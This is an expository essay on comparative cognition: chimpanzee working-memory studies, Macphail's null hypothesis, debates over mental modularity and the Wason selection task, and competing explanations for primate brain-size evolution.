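Kelly's squirrels beat people at remembering where acorns are, and a young chimpanzee named Ayumu seemed to beat them at remembering numbers. In Inoue and Matsuzawa's *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), three chimpanzee mothers and their young learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in ascending order on a screen. In the main test, five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appeared in scattered positions for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. The chimpanzees then had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. The shortest display, 210 milliseconds, is too short to look around the screen.

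Ayumu got about 80% of trials right at every duration. Nine university students did worse as the duration got shorter, and at 210 milliseconds they scored far below him. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults. Working memory is the capacity to hold information for a short time while using it.

However, Ayumu had practised more than the students. He did ten sessions of 50 trials, after long training on slower versions of the task, while each student did one session. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reported that two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practice. *Do young chimpanzees have extraordinary working memory?* (Cook and Wilson, 2010) reported that two trained students substantially outperformed him. Ayumu's advantage on five numerals was therefore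 probably due to practice.

It is less clear how humans compare with Ayumu on longer lists. Matsuzawa, in *Primate Memory*, maintains that no human has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy on nine numerals that stay visible until the first touch, even after a lot of practice. Roberts and Quillinan, in *The Chimp Challenge*, put a brief-display version online, and about 170 people played. On five numerals, 66 players came within 5% of Ayumu's score, though their task was easier because the numerals were always 1 to 5. On nine numerals shown for 210 milliseconds, players succeeded in only 75 of 2,347 attempts, and the best player succeeded in 18% of theirs. But the median player completed only 24 trials, so Ayumu may again have had the advantage of practice.

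Even if this chimpanzee really is better at the hardest versions, he is a weak example of adaptive specialisation, because he is only one animal and his mother scored below the average student. Roberts and Quillinan report Matsuzawa's suggestion that chimpanzees need to keep track of several attackers at once when groups fight. This is possible, but it is a guess made after the result.

Other tests suggest that chimpanzees have much less working memory than humans. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, review experiments and conclude that chimpanzees can hold two items in working memory, give or take one, while adult humans can hold about seven. They put chimpanzees at the level of a four- or five-year-old child. If they are right, Ayumu's performance reflects a narrow visual skill. The niche view would lead us to expect such skills, but nobody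 has yet connected this one to the chimpanzee's niche.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

Macphail's null hypothesis was to assume that non-human vertebrates are equal in intellect until somebody shows otherwise. This challenges all of these comparisons, including the careful ones. It covers both qualitative differences, where one species has a mechanism that another lacks, and quantitative differences, where a shared mechanism works better in one species.

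When one species outscores another, Macphail looks for an explanation in what Bitterman called contextual variables: how well the animals can see the stimuli, how easily they can make the required movement, how hungry they are and how much they want the reward. In the nutcracker experiment, the reward differed between species. Kamil and colleagues gave pine seeds to nutcrackers and pinyon jays, and mealworms to scrub jays and Mexican jays. This was sensible, since the last two species are less specialised on pine seeds and earlier work had shown that they would work for mealworms. But it meant that the two species that depend more on stored food got pine seeds and the two that depend less on it got mealworms.

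Some apparent differences in ability between species have turned out to depend on how the animals were tested. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, review matching experiments, in which an animal sees a sample and must then choose whichever of two stimuli is the same. Monkeys that learn this with one set of stimuli can do it with new ones, which suggests that they understand sameness. Pigeons appeared unable to transfer the skill in this way. Then experimenters required the pigeons to peck the sample 20 times before the choices appeared, and trained them with three stimuli instead of two. Two stimuli allow only four displays, so a pigeon can learn the right response to each, but three allow 12, which favors learning the general rule. With both changes, the pigeons handled new stimuli about as well as the monkeys did.

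Colombo and Scarf take this as support for half of Macphail's hypothesis. They find no qualitative differences among the animals they review, but they think species differ quantitatively in how much help they need from the experimenter. It seems right to count that as a difference, since a monkey can learn the rule after one response to each sample, with only two training stimuli, and the pigeon did not learn it in those conditions.

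Macphail himself admitted that nobody can list every contextual variable. Whenever a species fails a test, a defender of his hypothesis can propose another variable that the experimenters forgot to check. *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, which is sympathetic to him, accepts that the hypothesis may be impossible to disprove. This protects the hypothesis from bad evidence, but it also means that its survival is only weak support for it.

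Kamil's answer was to test the same species on several very different tasks. One contextual variable might favour nutcrackers in a maze, but separate variables are unlikely to favour them in a maze, in an operant chamber and in recovering their own seeds. This argument is more convincing if the results are consistent, but those from Gould-Beierle's maze do not entirely match the others.

Sara Shettleworth, a psychologist who worked on memory in food-storing birds, preferred to ask about particular abilities and whether ecology predicts which species have them. Bastos and Taylor make a similar criticism when they write that Macphail overlooks differences at finer, more ecologically relevant scales. Contextual variables explain such differences less well. A hungrier or calmer bird should do better with colours as well as locations, so neither state can explain an advantage in locations alone.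 Macphail could still say that the bird pays more attention to places, and that attention is not intellect. The disagreement would then be partly about the word "intelligence". If a species reliably remembers places better because it attends to them more, its mind is specialised, whether or not we call that a difference in intelligence.

Bastos and Taylor also argue that if species performed differently only because tests are unfair, the differences would be largest between distantly related species, whose senses and bodies are hardest to allow for. They say the evidence on hidden objects does not fit this pattern. In one test, an experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container behind several screens, leaves the reward behind one of them, and then shows the animal that the container is empty. Great apes, corvids and parrots can work out where to look. Four species of lemur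 fail, but they succeed when they can see the reward moving, so they evidently want it and can reach for it. Ring doves can find a hidden reward but also fail when it moves inside a container.

This is probably the most serious evidence against Macphail here, although the harder test might make extra demands on attention that have little to do with reasoning. But it gives the argument from niches little support, because apes, crows and parrots live in quite different ways, and an ability that they share but their closer relatives lack could well be broad. Someone who rejects Macphail's claim that all these species are equal can conclude either that they have different specialised abilities or that some have more of a general ability.

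Premise 1 is therefore true of some abilities. The rat's learning about tastes is the clearest example of an ability specialised for one kind of problem, and the nutcracker's memory is a reasonably good example of one fitted to a niche. Neither shows that all abilities are like this, since researchers chose to study these two because they looked specialised. The nutcracker's advantage also extends to artificial tasks without stored seeds, which led Kamil and colleagues to speak of "some kind of general spatial memory ability".

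## The case for a mind made of specialised mechanisms

According to premise 2, the human mind is a collection of specialised abilities. Evidence from nutcrackers and rats cannot show whether this is true, and the case for it comes mainly from evolutionary psychology. Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and others argue that natural selection gave people many mental mechanisms, each suited to a problem that our hunter-gatherer ancestors faced repeatedly, such as choosing a mate or spotting a cheat. They often call these mechanisms modules, but the word also has an older, stricter meaning, and the two meanings have caused much confusion.

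### Two meanings of "module"

The philosopher Jerry Fodor introduced the stricter meaning in a 1983 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains that he listed nine features and counted a system as a module if it had most of them. A typical module is fast, taking half a second or less. It is automatic, which is why English speakers cannot hear spoken English as mere noise. Most importantly, it is informationally encapsulated, meaning that it cannot use most of what the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions. They still look unequal to somebody who has just measured them, so the knowledge apparently does not affect how the visual system judges length.

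Fodor thought that perception and language work like this, but that deciding what to believe does not, because anything a person knows might turn out to be relevant. In principle, a fact about botany could bear on a question in astronomy. He therefore thought the mind has specialised systems for taking in information and a general-purpose centre for thinking about it. Some critics doubt that even the systems for taking in information are specialised in this way. People who see one flash while hearing two beeps report seeing two flashes, which suggests that vision is not closed to information from hearing.

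Cosmides, Tooby, the anthropologist Dan Sperber and the philosopher Peter Carruthers, by contrast, extend modules to reasoning, planning and decision-making. This requires a looser definition. Carruthers's modules have a particular function and can break down separately, but they may draw on some, though not all, of the information elsewhere in the mind. Others require only that a mechanism be specialised for some function. Steven Pinker, in a comment quoted in *pinker weighs in on the evolutionary psychology is impossible paper* (Why Evolution Is True, 2020), calls "module" a misleading metaphor and prefers to talk about specialisation.

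Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, argue for dropping the word "modularity" because the nearly 40-year debate over it rests on a confusion between two ways of describing a mind. One describes what the mind's mechanisms do, and the other describes an agent with beliefs and aims who controls some mental processes and not others. Encapsulation means that a process is independent of what the agent believes and wants, so it makes sense only in the second kind of description. Evolutionary psychologists use the first kind, and by modularity they mean functional specialisation. Showing that reasoning is open to all sorts of beliefs therefore does not refute them.

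Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, replies that this misdescribes both sides. Most defenders of massive modularity, the view that the whole mind consists of modules, also say that modules are domain-specific, and some opponents, including Macphail, attack that claim. Egeland seems right that this disagreement is real, and it is the one that matters for premise 2, which requires mechanisms that each work on one kind of problem. Working memory has a function, so it counts as a module in the loosest sense, but people use it for arithmetic, gossip and finding their way home. A mind made entirely of mechanisms like that could be very general.

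### Three arguments against a general-purpose mind

Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, accepts that some mental mechanisms are surely domain-general. Her claim is that they could not have produced adaptive behaviour without many specialised mechanisms around them. She and Tooby developed three arguments for this, which they set out most fully in the early 1990s. The first is about what counts as success:

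1. A learner needs a way to tell success from failure.
2. In evolution, success means leaving more descendants or helping relatives to do so, and nobody can observe this at the time of acting.
3. The signs that people can observe differ between domains. Sweetness is a good sign in a fruit but no guide to whether an ally is trustworthy.
4. A mechanism with a single standard of success would therefore do badly in most domains, so people must have several mechanisms.

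In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor replied that truth is the standard of success for beliefs in every domain. Somebody with true beliefs about fruit and allies can use them to get whatever they want. They need a variety of wants, which natural selection presumably supplied, but one reasoning system could serve them all. So the argument supports specialised motives better than it supports specialised reasoning. Garcia's rats are a partial exception, because their learning itself was specialised.

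The argument about experience concerns facts that nobody could learn in one lifetime:

1. Some good choices depend on patterns that appear only over many generations. The children of siblings, for example, are more likely to inherit harmful conditions.
2. One person sees too few such births to discover the pattern.
3. A mind that learned only from its own experience would therefore have no reason to avoid sex with siblings.
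4. People generally do avoid it, so natural selection must have built in a specialised mechanism.

Fodor objected to the last step. He accepted innate knowledge, but pointed out that it doesn't require specialised mechanisms, because a general-purpose reasoner could also be born knowing a great deal. Premise 3 also overlooks what people can learn from each other. A custom or taboo can preserve what a group has learned over centuries, and a child can learn it quickly. This doesn't explain how other animals avoid inbreeding, but it does weaken the argument as it applies to humans.

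The third argument, about the number of possibilities, is the most serious:

1. The number of possible plans and explanations grows explosively. With ten options at each of ten steps, there are ten billion plans.
2. No brain can examine them all.
3. A learner therefore needs assumptions that rule out nearly all of them in advance.
4. The right assumptions differ between domains, so a successful mind needs different mechanisms for different domains.

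The first three steps are hard to deny, but the philosopher Richard Samuels has questioned what follows from them. A mechanism with access to everything in memory does not have to search all of it, just as a library visitor doesn't have to read every book. One general mechanism might also use a store of specialised programs or facts, in which case the assumptions would be specialised but not the mechanism. AI systems that learn many subjects by one method are also relevant to this step.

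Fodor took the problem of too many possibilities more seriously than the other two arguments, but he did not think modules could solve it. If any belief can be relevant to any other, mechanisms with access to only part of what a person knows will miss things that people in fact notice. He concluded that nobody yet understands how thinking works, and that the standard picture of the mind as a computer probably cannot explain it.

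He also raised what he called the input problem. Suppose the mind has one mechanism for reasoning about exchanges and another for reasoning about dangers. Something has to direct each situation to the right mechanism, and because it must handle situations of every kind, it looks domain-general. The psychologist H. Clark Barrett has a good answer. In a cell, molecules drift about and each enzyme binds to those that fit it, without anything directing them there. Mental mechanisms might similarly take in whatever fits them from a shared pool of information. This shows that massive modularity is possible, though not that it is true.

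Carruthers also argues that complex minds should consist of separate parts because evolution can improve one part of a system only if the change does not disrupt the others. But many biological traits do not vary separately. Having two lungs, for instance, depends on the symmetrical development of the whole body, and similar constraints seem to apply to changing the size of one brain area alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that compelling general arguments for massive modularity are hard to find. Cosmides herself expected experiments to settle the question.

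### Cards, cassava and cheats

Her own experiments used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They show A, G, 7 and 8. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 7 on the other?

The answer is the A and the 8. The A might have a number other than 7 on its back, and the 8 might have an A, and either would break the rule. The 7 fits the rule whatever is on its back. Only about 10% of people get this right, and most choose the A and the 7 or the A alone.

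People do much better with some other rules of the same form. Suppose a police officer in a bar has to enforce the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Most people see that the officer should check a beer drinker's age and a 16-year-old's drink. Researchers in the 1980s mostly attributed this to familiarity. Nearly everybody has come across under-age drinking, so examples of people breaking the rule come easily to mind.

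Cosmides had a different explanation. Cooperation between unrelated individuals can evolve only if they can detect cheats, who take a benefit without paying its cost. She therefore predicted that people would have a mechanism that looks for cheats, and that it would work even with exchanges they had never heard of. To test this, she invented tribes with unfamiliar rules, such as "If a man eats cassava root, then he must have a tattoo ...", and put the same rule in two stories. The first made it a social contract, because cassava root was a rationed benefit that a man had to have a tattoo to earn. In the second, which involved no social contract, tattooed men lived in a different place from men without tattoos, and perhaps ate whatever grew there.

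She then switched the two halves of the rule, so that it read "If a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root." Logically, a man breaks this rule by having a tattoo and not eating cassava, but the cheat is still the man who eats cassava without a tattoo. People should therefore choose different cards than before if social contracts simply make them more logical, and the same cards if they are looking for cheats.

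Cosmides ran four experiments, each with 24 Harvard students. Two used tribal laws and two used bargains between individuals. The table shows the percentage of students who chose each pair of cards. The familiar descriptive rules were about which transport people take to which city.

| Rule and cards chosen | Law | Private bargain | Switched law | Switched private bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social contract: possible cheats | 75 | 71 | 67 | 75 |
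| Social contract: logically correct cards | 75 | 71 | 4 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar descriptive rule: logically correct cards | 21 | 25 | 12 | 25 |
| Familiar descriptive rule: logically correct cards | 46 | 38 | 50 | 58 |
| Abstract rule: logically correct cards | 25 | 29 | 12 | 33 |

Familiarity cannot explain these results, because the students had no experience of either version of the cassava rule. Better logic cannot explain them either, since almost nobody gave the logical answer to the switched contracts. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Reasoning about Social Exchange* says that the whole research programme has ruled out every alternative explanation its members know of.

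*Relevance theory explains the selection task* (Sperber, Cara and Girotto, 1995) argues that most people who attempt the Wason selection task work out what would make the rule worth stating and pick the cards that test that, without reasoning about the cards themselves. "If there is an A, there is a 7" suggests that some cards have both, so people check the A and the 7. But people sometimes state a rule to deny something. If Peter suggests buying cheap champagne and Mary replies that if it is real champagne, it is expensive, she is denying that cheap real champagne exists. To check her claim, people would look for champagne that is cheap, which leads them to the logically correct cards.

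Sperber and colleagues used this idea to work out how to make the puzzle easy. The exception to the rule should be easy to picture and matter in the story, and the rule should be a natural thing to say. In their best-controlled experiment, a journalist is writing about a small country whose prince claims it has no serious economic problems. In one version, the prince says that if a person is of working age, that person has a job. This denies that there is unemployment, and 70% of students chose the right cards. In the other version, he says that if a person is over 65, that person is without a job. The story and cards were the same, but nobody much cares whether some people over 65 have jobs, and 25% chose correctly.

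In another experiment, 65% succeeded when a character bet that any male volunteers for a childcare scheme would be married, compared with 16% when she bet that they would be dark-haired. "Bachelor" is a more familiar idea than "man without dark hair". None of these rules involves an exchange or a cheat, so people can solve the puzzle without a mechanism for detecting cheats, though such a mechanism might still exist. *Information gain explains relevance which explains the selection task* (Oaksford and Chater, 1995) offers another explanation that does not depend on cheats, in which people choose cards according to how much information they expect from each.

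These critics have more trouble explaining the switched rules. Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, answer that people do not take such rules literally. If I say "If you give me your watch, I'll give you $10", you would normally understand that you get the $10 only if you hand over the watch. Only I can break the literal promise, but the cards represent the people I made it to. The students could make sense of the question only by adding the unstated condition, and then the possible cheats were also the people who might have broken the rule. This explanation is plausible, but Sperber and Girotto offered it after the fact, whereas Cosmides had predicted the result.

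Sperber and Girotto have better evidence from an experiment in *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?* (Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues, 2001). The rule was that travellers to East Africa must have a cholera vaccination. When it was in force, 62% of participants checked the traveller going to East Africa and the one without a vaccination. When the story said that the rule had lapsed but some clients did not know, only 15% chose those two, while 71% looked for people who had gone to East Africa and been vaccinated unnecessarily. A mechanism for finding cheats could explain why people stopped looking for rule-breakers, but not why so many started looking for travellers who had been vaccinated unnecessarily.

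In 2000 Laurence Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby defended the original interpretation with the principle that when two mechanisms in the mind compete to deal with the same problem, the more specialised one should win. Sperber and Girotto reply that the two mechanisms don't compete, because a person has to understand the story before anything in the mind can recognise it as an exchange. By then, they think, understanding the story has already suggested which cards to pick.

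Fiddick and his colleagues had also reported new experiments, but in these they asked people directly to find possible cheats. When Sperber and Girotto gave people similar tasks, 68% correctly picked out possible cheats, 73% possible gliders, and 91% possible examples of food that was not Italian. Evidently, people who are asked directly to find something can do well even when it has nothing to do with cheating.

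These puzzles show that human reasoning depends heavily on subject matter, but they do not isolate a mechanism for social exchange. Studies of brain damage have not convincingly isolated one either, because people who lose the ability to reason about exchanges tend to have other social difficulties too. The alternative explanation also relies on a specialised mechanism, since Sperber and Girotto regard the ability to understand what people mean as an evolved module. That module does one specialised task, but it can do it for any subject people talk about, including cassava, champagne and unemployment.

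### General ability as a product of evolution

Some evolutionary psychologists think natural selection gave the mind general abilities as well as specialised ones. In a 2005 paper, Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald argued that selection can build a specialised mechanism only for a problem that recurs in much the same form over many generations. Our ancestors also faced problems that did not recur in this way, because their climate, neighbours and technology kept changing. General abilities, such as learning by association, seeing analogies and holding several things in mind at once, helped them deal with these problems. Evolved motives like hunger and fear gave them goals, and they used their general abilities to find new ways to reach those goals.

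This fits well with Fodor's answer to the argument about success. It also suggests why general ability might be worth having despite drawbacks such as a large brain and a long childhood. But an unpredictable environment does not by itself explain human intelligence. Many animals cope with one by breeding quickly or eating almost anything, so an account of general ability also has to explain why our ancestors adapted differently.

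In 2004 Satoshi Kanazawa proposed, as a compromise, that general intelligence began as a specialised mechanism for solving new problems. On his account, our ancestors could usually rely on their other mechanisms, but occasionally they met something like a flash flood or a fire started by lightning and had to reason out a response. Modern life is full of novelty, so an ability that was once a minor one now seems to matter everywhere. If he is right, intelligent people should be better than others at new kinds of problem, but no better at ancient ones such as finding a mate or dealing with cheats.

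Novelty is probably not a domain. New problems have nothing in common except that nobody has met them before, and a mechanism that works on all of them is domain-general by any ordinary definition. Denny Borsboom and Conor Dolan objected that Kanazawa had confused a measure of differences between people with an adaptation that people share.

Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues tested his prediction in 2011 by giving 112 people 70 puzzles of Wason's type. As Cosmides would expect, they did better on puzzles about social exchange and avoiding danger than on puzzles about arbitrary rules. But people who did well on one type tended to do well on the others, and those with higher general intelligence were more accurate overall. This counts against Kanazawa's sharp division between new problems and ancient ones. It also shows that subject matter can make a puzzle easier for nearly everybody while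 general ability still affects who solves it.

In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes accepts that adults have specialised mechanisms, but argues that many of the distinctively human ones come from culture. Her clearest example is reading. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so natural selection has not had time to build a mechanism for reading it. Yet practised readers read quickly and cannot help understanding a word they see, a particular area of the brain responds to written words, and brain damage can destroy reading while sparing speech. Reading therefore has several of the features on Fodor's list, even though children acquire it through lessons and practice.

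Heyes thinks that imitation, understanding other minds and even language develop in a similar way, from general processes of learning and attention and some inborn social tendencies. Her case is much more disputed for language, which children everywhere acquire on roughly the same schedule without formal teaching. But reading alone shows that a specialised mechanism in an adult need not be an adaptive specialisation. A mechanism for detecting cheats, if people have one, could also be learned. Cosmides acknowledged that her experiments did not test where it comes from, and her rivals Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had already suggested that people learn their rules for reasoning about permissions from ordinary experience.

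## Why primates evolved large brains

If our ancestors evolved general abilities, those abilities had to be useful enough to justify the large amount of energy that brains use. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud et al., 2022) puts the brain's share of the energy a person uses at rest at about 20% in adults and up to 66% in childhood. Biologists have therefore looked for something in the lives of primates that made a large brain worth having. The main candidates are dealing with companions, finding food and learning from others. Knowing which is right would not necessarily tell us what the human mind is specialised for.

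### Ways of measuring a brain

A mouse lemur's brain weighs less than 2 grams, a chimpanzee's up to 450 and a human's 1,300 to 1,400, according to *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, by the anthropologist Alex DeCasien. Brain size partly reflects body size. Elephants and whales have much larger brains than humans, but they need more of that tissue to run their bodies.

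Relative brain size allows for this by comparing a species' brain with the one we would expect in an animal of its weight. The expected size rises more slowly than weight. Grabowski and colleagues estimate that a primate species ten times as heavy as another should have a brain only about 3.6 times as large. The encephalisation quotient is the actual size divided by the expected size. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* gives humans a quotient of seven compared with other mammals and three compared with other primates. But it also notes that capuchin monkeys have higher quotients than gorillas, even though gorillas have greater cognitive ability.

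A third measure, the neocortex ratio, is the size of the neocortex divided by the size of the rest of the brain. The neocortex is the outer part of a mammal's brain and handles much of the animal's memory and learning.

Body weight explains most of the variation in brain size among primates, and the rival hypotheses all concern the rest. *Whatever you want* (Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind, 2019) found that body weight accounted for 94% of the variation across 40 species. Analyses that allow for common ancestry usually put the figure at 70% to 80%.

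Ancestry matters because related species are not independent data points. Suppose one ancestral monkey had a large brain and lived in a large group, and its descendants split into ten species that inherited both traits. They would look like ten cases of large brains occurring with large groups, but the traits would have come together only once, perhaps by chance. Researchers now usually account for this with a form of regression that gives less weight to similarities between close relatives, since shared ancestry makes those similarities likely.

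Grabowski and colleagues think the standard version of this method wrongly assumes that every species has already adapted fully to its present way of life. A monkey whose ancestors took up eating leaves fairly recently may still have a fruit-eater's brain. Using their own model, they estimate that brains adapt very slowly. In one analysis, a lineage needed about 49 million years to get halfway to the brain size that suited it, though the plausible range started at about 23 million years and had no upper limit.

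### Companions

Many primates live in groups whose members form lasting bonds. Each animal benefits from keeping track of these relationships, which quickly gets harder as the group grows. A group of ten has 45 possible pairs, and a group of fifty has 1,225. According to the social brain hypothesis, the difficulty of managing relationships selected for larger brains. Species that live in larger groups should therefore have larger brains, and especially a larger neocortex.

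Robin Dunbar, an evolutionary psychologist at Oxford, reported in 1992 that across 38 genera of primates, the neocortex ratio rose with average group size and showed no relationship with the percentage of fruit in the diet. Extending the trend to humans gave a group size of about 150, which became famous as Dunbar's number. The extrapolation has not held up well. When Wartel and colleagues added more data and allowed for shared ancestry, they got 22, with a 95% prediction interval that ran from almost zero to more than 300 million. That interval is so wide that 22 is no better an estimate than 150, and the data put practically no limits on the size of a human group.

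Dunbar still defends the wider hypothesis, which doesn't depend on that number. In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, Dunbar (2026) argues that primates that moved into more dangerous habitats needed larger groups for protection, that larger groups required larger brains, and that a richer diet then supplied the energy. He compared pairs of primate species and found that the species with the larger group tended to have the larger brain for its body size (r = 0.61).

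### Food

The older explanation is that primates needed large brains to find food. Leaves are easy to find, but fruit is scattered, ripens at particular times and often has a protective skin. An animal that lives on fruit might therefore benefit from a better memory for places and seasons and more flexible ways of getting at its food. If this explanation is right, fruit-eaters should have larger brains than leaf-eaters, and species that range over more ground should have larger brains than those that range over less.

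DeCasien began her doctorate convinced by the social hypothesis. Then she noticed that two studies claiming to support it had conflicting results. One found the largest brains in monogamous primates, and the other found them in species whose groups contain several males and several females. The studies had analysed different species, so she, Scott Williams and James Higham assembled a much larger sample of more than 140 species. In their 2017 paper, fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters of the same body size, and neither mating system nor group size explained the differences. DeCasien still sees a role for social life. In the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017), she says that foraging, social structures and cognitive abilities probably evolved together.

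Diet may be linked to brain size because fruit provides more usable energy than leaves, rather than because finding fruit takes intelligence. The extra energy could sustain a large brain that evolved for some other purpose, which is how Dunbar interprets the link. Grabowski and colleagues likewise attribute most of the dietary effect to leaves. In their analysis of 128 species, lineages that specialised in leaves evolved relatively smaller brains, probably because leaves take a lot of energy to digest. They also found that more complex social lives went with larger brains. Diet, mating system and group size together explained 31% of the variation left over after body size, which is only about 6% of the total.

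*Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates* (Powell, Isler and Barton, 2017) found that the size of a species' home range, the area it regularly uses, predicted brain size more consistently than diet did. If food mattered only as a source of energy, we would expect diet to be the better predictor. But species that eat more fruit also tend to have larger ranges, so the two effects are difficult to separate.

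One version of the food hypothesis links large brains to the use of hands. Many primates eat things they first have to dig up, crack or peel, and controlling these movements takes extra brain tissue. *Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand* (2025) tests this idea by comparing brain size with thumb length in 95 living and fossil primates, and finds that the two evolved together. If much of the extra tissue controls the fingers, a larger brain need not mean better reasoning.

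### Why the studies disagree

Powell and colleagues tested whether the results depended on the data by running the same analysis on two collections of field observations, each covering about 100 species, with the same brain measurements. Home range appeared in all seven of the best-supported models, and group size in only two. However, when they matched the two datasets species for species, diet was the significant predictor in one and home range in the other.

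Part of the trouble is that behaviour varies widely within species. In one population of yellow baboons, groups ranged from 8 to 44 animals. Across baboon populations, estimates differ about 20-fold for group size and about 100-fold for home range. Researchers have to reduce this variation to one number per species, and careful researchers can reasonably choose different numbers.

Wartel and colleagues varied the method instead. They ran a regression for every combination of six possible causes of brain size, always controlling for body weight. Each predictor appeared in 32 models of whole-brain size and 32 of neocortex size. For four of the six, the table shows the number of models in which the predictor was significant, meaning that a link at least as strong would arise by chance less than one time in 20.

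| Predictor | Whole brain (of 32) | Neocortex (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit in diet | 26 | 0 |
| Number of females in group | 4 | 32 |
| Life span | 26 | 6 |
| Rate of innovation | 0 | 0 |

They also repeated DeCasien's analysis. With different brain data, group size became significant and eating fruit was not. With her brain data and fuller information on diet and groups, neither was significant. They write that they could have found support for any hypothesis they liked, and conclude that nobody is justified in calling any one factor the main cause.

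They are right to be cautious, but in their own results diet predicts the size of the whole brain relative to the body well, while group size predicts measures of the neocortex well. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, found much the same split across 44 published analyses. Sociality was associated with absolute brain volume and with the size and ratio of the neocortex, while diet was associated with relative brain size. The two hypotheses may therefore partly explain different aspects of brain size.

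The pattern might also come from the choice of species. Most neocortex studies use measurements that Heinz Stephan and colleagues published in 1981, which cover relatively few primates. When Powell and colleagues restricted their own data to those species, group size became a significant predictor even of whole-brain size, but the effect was weak when they included more species. Dunbar's 2026 analysis uses only the 1981 measurements. He has good reasons, since these are weights of actual brains and bodies from the same specimens, whereas most larger datasets use skull volume. But accurate measurements do not rule out the possibility that this sample of species happens to favour his hypothesis.

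The statistics also can't show which trait came first. In his 2026 paper, Dunbar uses path analysis, which fits correlations to a diagram of causes, to argue that group size drove brain size and not the reverse. Powell and colleagues had already objected that this technique only arranges correlations to fit a causal story someone has proposed. Dunbar and Shultz themselves wrote in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (2017) that virtually all studies of the subject rely on correlations.

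Whole-brain size may also be the wrong measure. When a nocturnal lineage becomes active by day, its visual areas tend to grow and its areas for smell tend to shrink, so total size may hardly change even though the brain has adapted a great deal. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates* (2024) therefore recommends comparing specific regions and mental operations.

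Studies of other animals have not settled the question. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (2025) supports the social hypothesis by comparing fish within a single wild species, which avoids many of the problems of comparing distant relatives. But *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) reports that social life does not explain brain size in octopuses, squid and their relatives. Large brains can evidently evolve in more than one way, so the explanation for primates may not apply to other animals.

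### Brain size and self-control

All of this research uses brain size as a stand-in for ability. In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues tested ability directly in 567 animals of 36 species, using two tasks that require an animal to hold back an obvious response. In one, the animal learned that food was always in the same place, then watched the experimenter move it, and failed if it went to the old place. In the other, the animal learned to take food from an opaque cylinder by reaching in at the side. The experimenter then substituted a transparent cylinder, and the animal failed if it reached straight for the food and hit the wall.

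Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success on the tests. Relative brain size was a weaker predictor, and group size did not usefully predict success. Among primates, species with more varied diets did better, which gives some support to the food hypothesis. The result for absolute volume complicates the evidence from fruit, however, because DeCasien and her colleagues were explaining relative brain size.

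Later tests on birds do not fit the primate results well. Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018), in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, gave the cylinder task to great tits, whose brains are about 0.1% the volume of a chimpanzee's. The birds succeeded 80% of the time, nearly as often as apes and crows. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* reports that, among pheasants, the poorer performers had broader diets, the opposite of the pattern in primates. Performance on a cylinder task probably depends on other factors besides brain size, including how an animal normally approaches food.

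*The comparative science of "self-control"* makes the more basic criticism that MacLean and colleagues did not study the evolution of self-control, a term that usually means giving up a smaller reward now for a larger one later. Not bumping into a transparent wall is a simpler skill. Two tasks of this kind can't show whether brain size predicts general ability across species.

### Learning from others

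An animal can avoid a lot of trial and error by copying others. A young animal that learns well from its group how to open a particular nut or which plant to avoid gets the benefit without the risk. According to the cultural hypothesis, larger brains evolved because they help animals store and manage what they learn. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) uses a mathematical model of this idea to predict that brain size, group size and the length of childhood are connected. Because a larger group contains more knowledge to learn, a correlation between brain size and group size does not by itself favour Dunbar's explanation over this one.

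Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, tested a more distinctive prediction. If selection for learning from others also improves the ability to learn alone, the more sociable of two closely related species should be better at solving problems by itself. Sumatran orang-utans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones. Forss and colleagues tested both in zoos, where their living conditions were similar, and the Sumatrans solved problems better. The Sumatrans were also more cautious and less rough with the equipment, so temperament might explain part of the result. Two species also provide only one comparison, so any other difference between Sumatran and Bornean life could be responsible.

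In the best-known test, from 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of physical and social tasks to chimpanzees, orang-utans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. According to the summary in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, the children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, but the children clearly beat both species of ape on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence than apes. They argued that humans evolved special skills for learning from other people, which let children absorb a culture.

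However, the chimpanzees were about ten years old on average, while the children had most of their development ahead of them. Human adults can do physics and engineering, which no chimpanzee can. So the equal scores on physical tasks show which skills humans develop first, not the limit of what the human brain can do. This still fits the cultural hypothesis, in which social learning develops early and people acquire most other skills through it.

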